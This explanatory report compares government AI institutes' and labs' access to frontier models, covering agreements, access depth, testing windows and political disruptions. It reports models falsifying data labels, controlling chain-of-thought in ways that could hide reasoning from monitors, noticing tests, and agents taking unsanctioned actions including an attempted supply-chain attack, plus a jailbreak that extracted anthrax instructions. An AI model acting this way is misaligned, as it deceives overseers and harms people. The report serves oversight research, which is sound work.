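# Access to frontier AI models at government AI institutes and at AI labs, and what it means for choosing where to work

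## The institutes and the agreements that give them access

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies, known as labs, train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Studying how these models could cause harm requires access to them, which two kinds of employer can provide. The labs employ safety staff who work on the company's own models. Britain and the United States also have government institutes that test the labs' models, often through pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before its release. The institutes don't train frontier models themselves, so before release they can work only on what the labs choose to share.

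In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni described the work they had done as safety staff at OpenAI before the company fired them in the autumn of 2026. Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and investigated why this had become harder with OpenAI's Astra-class models. An outsider probably couldn't do that investigation without knowing a good deal about how the company trained the models. Wang co-led the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni worked on tests of whether models behave as intended. The lab and institute careers do overlap, since Wang had led a team at the British institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025.

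### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak told The New York Times that the pace of AI development had surprised even the lab heads (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). His government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, which spent four months building a team. On 2 November 2023, as the first AI Safety Summit closed at Bletchley Park, the government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*).

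The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), sets out the institute's mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It also lists three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing foundational safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The institute is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for decisions to release models. Ministers justified creating it partly on grounds of access. Few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, most of that work took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Ministers also said that only governments could run tests touching national security, because those tests draw on very sensitive knowledge.

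In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute reported 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of that year. It was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. By mid-2026 it reported more than 100 technical staff, funding of £66 million per financial year, and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. It has moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. Despite the new name, its research areas still include alignment (how reliably AI systems behave as intended) and control (how people can oversee systems that may not), as well as cyber attacks, safeguards and the influence of AI on people's views.

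### The American institute

The US institute has had three names in about three years. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department established after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science, and its job was to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines for safe AI.

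In June 2025 the Trump administration changed the name and purpose of the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would evaluate American and adversary AI systems, track international competition in AI, and help guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Its work on dangerous capabilities would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The examples do not include loss of human control over AI, which UK AISI studies directly. A researcher interested in misaligned AI would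 therefore have found a clearer fit at UK AISI than at CAISI, regardless of which models each institute could obtain.

By November 2026 the body had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press put its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, and noted that it had no permanent leader. Funding also affects access indirectly, because even if a lab sends both institutes the same model, the one with fewer people and less computing power will learn less from it in the same number of days.

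### From a summit promise to signed agreements

The promises of access came before the institutes. In June 2023 Sunak told London Tech Week that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would give British researchers early access to their models for safety research, Morrison reports in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. At Bletchley that November, eight companies agreed to "deepen" the access they gave to future models before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and Sunak presented this as a landmark agreement.

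The companies agreed to less in writing. In the summit's statement on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), companies and governments "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models, but no company undertook to give a particular model to a particular institute by a particular date. Governments acknowledged a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries", both before and after deployment. Read literally, that wording makes the US government responsible for the testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Britain's claim to a role in testing them rests on a reservation that follows, which preserves each government's responsibility to protect its own citizens wherever companies deploy the models. Britain also set itself the milestone of having its evaluations ready for the models due in 2024.

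That vagueness caused trouble within months. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported friction between the labs and the institute over testing, and China Daily quoted the responses. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said companies had "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". A government spokesperson called pre-deployment access "one of the key agreements companies signed up to" at the summit and said testing was already under way. That spring Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only major lab letting the institute test models before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

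It is hard to establish how slow the labs were, because both sides keep quiet about models that are not yet public. The institute had said in its February report that pre-deployment testing had begun, and it claimed "several" such tests in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which looked back on its first year. So the labs probably did share something, but later and less evenly than Sunak's announcement implied. Even if they were slow, the British government could not point to a clause they had broken.

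The U.S. arrangements were more formal. On 29 August 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each agreement would give the institute "access to major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company and the institute would also jointly research how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

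These agreements survived the change of president in revised form. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said the OpenAI and Anthropic deals were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". The institute then had agreements with five American developers.

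UK AISI has continued to add agreements, including a new memorandum with Google DeepMind on joint research, which AISI says expands an existing partnership.

### What the labs have agreed to supply

NIST's May 2026 notice, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives more detail than the 2024 notice. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. Staff from other parts of government may take part. The agreements support testing in classified settings, whereas Lutnick's 2025 plan had given CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations. The notice contains nothing about working with the British institute.

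CAISI also said that developers "frequently" supply models with "reduced or removed safeguards". In these safeguards-off versions, the lab has turned down the model's refusals or safety filters so that testers can measure everything it is able to do. The New York Times watched a UK AISI team try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot that still had its safeguards. The chatbot refused, so the team bombarded it with thousands of automated prompts until it complied. Such a test measures how well the safeguards hold, but it is a poor measure of the model's knowledge of anthrax, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model has dangerous knowledge. With a safeguards-off version, testers can measure that knowledge directly and so estimate what an attacker could do after breaking the safeguards or stealing the model.

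"Frequently" is not "always", however, and CAISI did not say which developers do this or for which models.

It is also unclear which of a model's many checkpoints (versions saved during training) the institutes receive. Testers may get an earlier version before release than the one the public gets, in which case their results may not apply exactly to the released model. A series of checkpoints is more useful to researchers than a single one, since comparing them can show when in training a worrying behaviour appeared. In *Early lessons*, the British institute described testing at intervals across a model's life, including during training, as a "more sophisticated approach" than its practice at the time. Neither American announcement mentions checkpoints.

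Other gaps in the two announcements matter just as much to someone who would have to do the work:

- NIST gave no minimum period of access, although the British institute's most thorough tests can take several weeks.
- "Major new models" has no published definition, so a lab has room to decide that an update does not count.
- NIST did not say whether testers may inspect or retrain a model, or only send it questions and read the answers.
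- There is no word on who may publish the results.
- There is no stated penalty for a company that delivers late or withdraws.

CAISI said the parties drafted the 2026 agreements to be flexible enough to respond to further advances in AI. That flexibility could let a lab widen or narrow access without a new negotiation, and the public would have no text to check the change against.

The British institute advertises "privileged access" to the labs' "development approaches", but the New York Times reported in May 2026 that its researchers do not receive information about how top models are trained. Both could be true if lab staff describe their general methods to the institute but withhold the specifics. An applicant should not assume from the institute's phrase that its researchers see what lab employees see.

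### Voluntary on both sides of the Atlantic

Companies give this access voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI "has no legal power to compel companies to share models" and relies on their goodwill. Only new legislation could change that, and in October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". But the legal changes then under consideration, described in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), mainly concerned protecting essential services and reporting AI incidents rather than requiring companies to share models.

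Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 illustrates the limits of voluntary access commitments. Google DeepMind was among the companies at Bletchley and had promised early access even before that, but it gave UK AISI no access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, as TIME confirmed in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute, but did not show that it had done so before release. Sixty UK lawmakers responded with an open letter asking Google to clarify its commitment, which was about as much as anyone could do because Google had broken no law.

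The American agreements are also voluntary, and the administration has chosen to keep them that way. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, created a voluntary framework for national security assessments of frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). That August, the White House announced a framework for evaluating the models' capabilities but decided not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). One government can also delay another's access. In September 2026, the White House asked labs to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and British access resumed after 17 days.

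Still, the institutes have made much progress since 2023, when the British government wrote that most evaluations of advanced AI took place inside the companies. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking ability, and UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team that attacks models' safeguards, chose the job over a technology job in San Francisco. Other researchers now face the same decision, and the practical question for them is whether the agreements let a government researcher do the work that once required a job at a lab.

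## What government researchers can do with a model, and for how long

What a researcher can learn about a model depends on the depth and duration of their access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the access that labs give outside testers into three depths: black-box, grey-box and white-box.

### Three depths of access

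With black-box access, a researcher sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. The outputs sometimes include the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Access to checkpoints and to versions with safeguards turned off also counts as black-box, because the researcher still only sends inputs and reads outputs. Black-box access is enough to look for dangerous capabilities, try to get past refusals, and watch how a model behaves in a simulated job.

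Black-box testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and rare behaviour takes many attempts to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an example from Apollo Research, a private evaluator. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). A tester with only 100 runs would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification (0.9983¹⁰⁰).

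Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. A tester might see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word or piece of a word. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of opening its answer with a particular word, a tester with log-probabilities can read that chance off a single query instead of sampling thousands of answers to estimate it. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on the tester's own data. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the model doesn't show when a tester just asks, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model could do for an attacker.

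White-box access is full access to a model's weights (the numbers set during training), its activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (which show how small changes to the weights would alter the output). Researchers with this access can look for internal signs of deception that don't appear in the text, change the activations partway through a run, or retrain the model towards any goal they can write down. On open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, researchers have used white-box methods to find harmful behaviour that input-output testing missed. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box testing on a lab's closed model.

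They also combined depth with information and time to make three overall access levels, which they matched to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI:

- Level 1 is black-box access with basic information about the model, and might suit a minor update.
- Level 2 is grey-box access with a detailed account of the lab's own testing methods, for a model that is much more capable than the last.
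- Level 3 is white-box access with full internal reports and details of the training data, for cases where the decision to release depends on the results.

All three levels assume at least 20 working days. The paper judged Level 2 "clearly within reach" for labs today.

### What the institutes get and what lab staff get

No public source directly compares the access that government and lab researchers have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that labs usually grant deeper access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The comparison therefore has to come from system cards (the safety reports labs publish with new models), the institutes' own posts, and job adverts. Labs and institutes both have reasons to make the access sound generous.

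UK AISI gets some models before the public does, but not all of them. In November 2025 it published alignment tests that covered a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. In April 2026 it reported on pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, as part of an ongoing collaboration with Anthropic. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the institute tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview about a month after the first. The institute has since tested a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2. However, Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

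Two snapshots a month apart are still much less than lab staff can use. The Astra system card comes closest to a direct comparison, because UK AISI and OpenAI staff both studied whether people could monitor Astra by reading its chain of thought. UK AISI had access to the raw reasoning and gave the model instructions about how to write it. Astra complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a bad sign, because a model that can control its written reasoning may be able to hide things there.

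OpenAI's staff found the same change with their own tests and could then start looking for the cause. Their measurements from different points in training showed this control increasing during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Because they also knew how the company had trained the model, they could say they were fairly confident that they had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it, and quite confident that changes to the architecture were not responsible. They had not found the cause when OpenAI published the card. But UK AISI, with the access the card describes, could do little more than detect the change.

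A lack of information about training also weakened the institute's other results. UK AISI estimated how hard a maths problem Astra could solve without writing any reasoning, but warned that contamination (having the test problems, or something close to them, in the training data) might have inflated the estimate. A lab employee with permission to search that data could check. The institute also found unclear phrases in Astra's reasoning, and expected that some would make sense to a reader with the right context, such as OpenAI's internal classification levels for cyber requests. According to Charnock and colleagues, no frontier lab appears to have told outside evaluators anything about its training data beyond basics such as which topics it excluded.

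The institutes' deepest documented access has been to the labs' safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the safeguards fit together, known weaknesses, and the scores the filters assign, which counts as grey-box access. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from September 2025, describes it as "in-depth model access" that included non-public tools. UK AISI says that by July 2026 it was also attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally to watch their own models. A researcher who wants to work on safeguards therefore gives up less by choosing an institute than one who wants to study how training produces misaligned behaviour.

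Labs do share versions of their models with the safeguards off. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, such a version of Astra, and CAISI says it receives them frequently. There is less evidence on fine-tuning. Labs have let some outsiders fine-tune models on their own data, but Charnock and colleagues did not identify the institutes as having this access.

Job adverts provide some evidence, although they are written to attract applicants. AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, which closed in June 2026, was for a team that studies whether people can still oversee models as they become less transparent. It offered "unique access to reasoning traces from multiple labs" and pre-release access to several frontier models. It also listed white-box methods, such as probes that read a model's activations, but the experiments it described on how misalignment arises use open-weight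 models. This is consistent with the other evidence that the institute reads frontier models' reasoning but does at least some of its research into the causes of misalignment on open-weight models.

Researchers who use open-weight models work with systems that lag behind the newest closed models, at least on cyber tasks. In July 2026, UK AISI found that leading open models performed about as well on these tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This lag may not matter much for basic research on how misalignment develops. It matters more for studying a problem that first appears in the newest models, as the sharp loss of monitorability did in Astra.

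Institute researchers may also see some of the labs' internal test results. The advert mentioned reviewing labs' risk assessments and safety cases before deployment decisions, which most outsiders don't get to do. Anthropic redacted some passages from the risk report on Mythos Preview that it published in April 2026. It made the missing text available to its technical employees in general, but only to "some external reviewers". Sometimes outsiders get only an assurance, which is useful but which they can't check. OpenAI once attested to METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

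A job at a lab doesn't guarantee the deepest access either. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints, tightened access controls on them, and restricted internal use of the model for an initial period before making it available to more staff. A new safety researcher there might need permission for experiments they had assumed would be routine. Applicants to either kind of employer should ask what the team they would join can use, since the employer's general level of access may be a poor guide.

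### How long testers have

Charnock and colleagues describe a range from no access before release, to less than a week, to assessments of more than 20 working days. They found no frontier company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 working days, which is the minimum the EU code considers appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which on time alone falls well short of even Level 1.

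Short windows have been a problem since the institutes' early joint work. The British and American institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December. Charnock and colleagues argue that longer testing could lead to clearer conclusions, citing AISI's work from 2024. They say that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests, and so tend to find only the obvious problems.

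Nearly two years after the o1 test, UK AISI still ran short of time on Astra. It completed four tests of how easily people could monitor the model, but not the tests in which the model carries out longer tasks using tools. The institute could say that Astra had abilities that might help it evade monitors, but it had not directly tested whether Astra does so and made no claim about it. Apollo had three days, and could run the model at high volume with its reasoning visible for only two of them. It concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, partly because of the short window and partly because Astra so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

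Suppose a study needs three rounds of experiments, each lasting ten working days, and the results of each round determine the design of the next. The study takes 30 working days. Researchers with 20 working days of access to the model could finish only two rounds, and those with five days could finish only half of the first. Extra staff could speed up each round, but they couldn't start the second until they had results from the first.

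The researchers could continue after release using the public version, but it has safeguards switched on, limits how many queries a user can send, and may differ from the checkpoint they started with. Lab staff also face launch deadlines, but they usually keep access to the model after release, so they can finish the third round late and still get results comparable with the earlier rounds.

Longer windows have drawbacks. A lab may have to delay a launch, and it has to find staff to support the testers. The model also has more time to change before release.

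The time testers need also depends on how deep their access is. Log-probabilities can save time because testers need fewer samples to get a precise answer. White-box methods tend to need more time, and Charnock and colleagues pair them with access windows of over 20 working days. An institute with full access to a model's internals for only five days could therefore do much less with it than the phrase "full access" suggests.

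### Risks that arise before release testing

Even a long testing window before release can come too late, because labs use their models internally first, and an outside tester who receives a near-final version misses that period. In the spring of 2026, while Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from the public, it reported using the model heavily for coding, generating data and other work in which the model acts on its own. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before allowing this wider internal use. The most concerning behaviour appeared only after that review, while staff were using the model under monitoring, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

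UK AISI has been moving towards these earlier stages. In October 2026 it published the technical practices it thinks frontier AI organisations most urgently need as they develop models. It has also built simulations to test how a model might behave as a coding assistant inside an AI company, including whether the model would sabotage safety research.

Lab staff can study the same question with much better material. For Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks that its employees had given to earlier coding agents, replayed them with the new model, and counted how often it overstepped. The replay was also imperfect because it used simulated tools, but the tasks and the code were real. UK AISI has to invent a plausible company, and frontier models are increasingly good at noticing when a setting is artificial. The lab has real tasks because its own employees use its models for their work, and a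 longer testing window would not give the institute such tasks.

### Why labs limit access, and whether they need to

Labs have reasonable grounds to limit access. Outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design. Notes from fine-tuning experiments or attacks on safety filters would help criminals if they leaked. Evaluators who work with several companies can unintentionally pass know-how between them, which is a particular worry with an institute that tests models from most of the leading labs. Supporting outside testers also takes staff away from other work.

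During a routine cyber test at UK AISI in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, and changed the security of its testing systems. A lab could fairly cite this incident when deciding what to send AISI. But labs have had similar trouble in-house, and OpenAI imposed strict new controls on its own training and testing after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AISI incident is therefore a stronger argument for better containment wherever testing happens than for keeping testing inside the labs.

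The main argument for deeper access is that shallow access produces weaker findings. Black-box tests have proved unreliable at detecting backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular input sets off. A clean result can mean that the model is safe or that the testers never found the trigger. Charnock and colleagues think labs can manage most of the security risk by letting testers run deeper analyses through an interface that leaves the weights on the lab's servers. Other options include accounts that expire, supervised work on the lab's premises, and non-disclosure agreements. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms.

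This reply is convincing for log-probabilities and limited fine-tuning, since labs have provided both to outsiders before. It is less convincing for full white-box work, because some of the privacy-preserving tools that might make it safe are still too slow or cumbersome for very large models, and secure enclaves (protected computing environments) still require all parties to be online at the same time. On-site work could avoid some of these problems if the lab were willing to host it.

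### Comparing models from rival labs

Government researchers can study several companies' models more closely than staff at any one lab can. An Anthropic employee ordinarily can't test OpenAI's next model before release, or read its raw reasoning afterwards, because OpenAI gives customers only summaries. UK AISI says it has reasoning traces from several labs, and the advert proposed using them to build a benchmark that compares how easily people can monitor different companies' models. AISI says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years.

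Comparing models from several companies can answer questions that one lab can't answer alone. If one company's models become harder to monitor, the cause could be something specific to its training or a general result of making models more capable. A researcher who can run the same test on three companies' models has a good chance of telling which. They still won't know what each company did differently in training unless the companies tell them, so the comparison may only narrow down the cause.

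The sensitive national security knowledge that ministers cited when they founded the institute should help its testers most in assessing the risks of weapons and cyber attacks. It helps less with misalignment, where the most useful private information is about how the labs train their models.

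## How dependable the access is

Three parties can interrupt a government researcher's access to a frontier model. The lab can decline to share the model, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The government of the lab's home country can restrict who receives it. The institute's own government can cut the budget, change the institute's purpose or remove its leaders. UK AISI has little power over the American labs or the American government. The US institute answers to the same government as most of the labs, which makes American models easier to obtain but leaves its researchers more exposed to the decisions of a single administration.

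### How UK AISI missed Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI. In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) described this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Only US organisations received the model, though Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners abroad.

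Some private evaluators had good access in the meantime. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that METR had access to it for ten business days, could read its reasoning, and received its scores on 212 benchmarks. METR also interviewed an Anthropic researcher. The card's sections on outside tests of research ability and cyber safeguards name METR and three other organisations (Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan), but they don't name either government institute.

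UK AISI could still use Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, but it was a poor substitute for cyber testing. When Fable's filters flag a cyber request, most interfaces pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a model from an earlier generation. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 therefore performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, so a British tester with only the public version would mostly have been measuring the older model. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5.

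With early access to both models, UK AISI could also have made a useful direct comparison between Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. UK AISI had just measured the same ability in GPT-6 Astra, which it tested around the time of that model's release in early September.

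Anthropic did not explain why it withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI's pre-release testing, or link the decision to the July incident in the institute's cyber testing, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). The Cabinet Office said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". But the Financial Times heard of private concern in Whitehall and at the institute, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes British fears that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

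### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The stated aim was to ensure US systems were secure before partners received the models. This is a reasonable concern with a model that can write working exploits, since early warning gives defenders time to fix their software. A senior official added that the companies were American and that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model".

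That last claim is hard to reconcile with events over the summer. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 even though the US government had also limited that model to selected American organisations. The institute then tested Astra in the same week that it had no access to Mythos 5.1. American testers may already have finished with Mythos 5 and Astra, in which case the order of review was the same each time. If they hadn't, the policy was newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

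It is also unclear whether Anthropic or the government was responsible for omitting Mythos 5.1. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) writes that a White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. Stan says more cautiously that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request. If Butcher is right, the request must have reached Anthropic more than three weeks before Politico reported it.

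Press accounts differ on which models the institute missed. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. If the institute missed these too, Anthropic would have left it out twice in a month, and OpenAI would also have left it out. Stan names only Mythos 5.1, which is the one clear case. The other three are possible but unconfirmed.

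The companies had reason to take this request seriously, even though it was not a legal order. In July, CNBC's sources said that the White House was already deciding who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, while the White House insisted that participation was voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Britain responded mainly through diplomacy. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), developers could now share models with the British before release without coming into conflict with the administration. The reversal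 did not require them to do so.

Testing did resume. UK AISI worked on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November.

The 17 days between the two news reports included 11 working days, one more than METR had with Mythos 5.1, so an interruption of that length can use up an entire testing window. The gap was longer for Anthropic's models, because 40 days passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and the reported reversal. A researcher whose project depended on that model would have lost the chance to influence its safeguards before launch, whatever happened in October.

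### The US institute

The US institute is better placed to receive American models, and a rule that American testers go first would help it further. Its troubles in 2026 came from its own government. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

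The institute has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a similar account from The Information, in which three senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office had asked the labs to hold their models back from the British.

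Critics worry that the White House could politicise the institute's decisions and alter or bury findings that are awkward for the AI industry. The president has said he wants AI companies to police themselves, so an alarming test result could embarrass his administration as well as the lab. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but without published reports, outsiders have little chance of noticing.

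Others argue that being closer to the president could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs because its budget is so small. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department were a reason for the move. An evaluator may also achieve more by warning decision-makers directly than by publishing a report they never read.

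These arguments are compatible, since the institute could gain staff and influence while losing the freedom to publish. Its researchers would have dependable access to models but would rely on the White House to act on what they found. UK AISI, by contrast, still publishes its work but can lose access to the models.

### Whether lab staff have more secure access

The September request did not stop Anthropic's staff from using Mythos 5.1 extensively in their daily work. Lab staff can also use models that outsiders may never see. The Mythos 5.1 system card mentions two, called only Model 1 and Model 2, that Anthropic has no plans to release publicly. An institute whose agreement promises access before release has no obvious claim to a model that the lab never releases.

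An individual employee's access is less secure than the lab's. A lab researcher who is fired loses access to all of the company's unreleased models at once, and probably for good. OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who had been studying its models. A lab can also limit a model to certain teams, as OpenAI did at first with Astra, or move a researcher to other work. Government researchers face more frequent interruptions from outside their organisation, but they usually keep their jobs and can work on another lab's model in the meantime.

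Nationality can affect access too. In June 2026 the US government imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that essentially banned foreign users from both (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Access was suspended on 12 June, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page from the software vendor Bike4Mind. The Commerce Department feared that users could bypass the models' guardrails. Security leaders objected that the controls put defenders at a disadvantage (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*), and the government later lifted the controls.

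It is unclear whether the restriction applied to Anthropic's own employees. Stan, citing Bloomberg, writes that the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to "any foreign national". A broad reading would include a British researcher at the company's San Francisco office. But "releasing" a model more naturally means supplying it to customers, so staff may have kept using the models as before.

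US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, although they exempt permanent residents. A future order could therefore bar some foreign staff from using a model that their American colleagues could still use. A non-American who chooses a US lab to escape the uncertainty at UK AISI may still depend on US government decisions. Asking what happened to foreign staff in June would help them judge this risk before accepting an offer.

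### Proposals for firmer access

Requiring access by law could make it more dependable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation that would require outside testing of frontier models and place evaluators inside the labs. Two months earlier, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without British testing. Evaluators inside a lab could also test models that the lab only uses internally, which a duty to test before release would not cover.

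David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The worry is fair if the labs choose their evaluators or write the tests. It is a weaker objection to compulsory access itself, because a lab gives up some control when it can no longer refuse a tester.

However, an American law would not necessarily help British researchers. Congress could require tests by the US institute without changing UK AISI's access, or it could write the "America first" order of review into law. The important detail for them would be whether the law recognised evaluators from allied governments.

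Parliament could instead require labs to submit models before offering them in Britain. The labs want British customers, so this would give ministers some leverage. But Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, so the law would not have covered that release. If the White House told a lab to withhold a model that the law did cover, the lab would probably delay its British launch rather than defy its own government.

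An agreement between the two governments would address that conflict, for example by setting a maximum length for the American review. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common international safety standards. Because Trump prefers to let the labs police themselves, a narrow deal on the timing of tests looks more achievable than shared rules for the labs.

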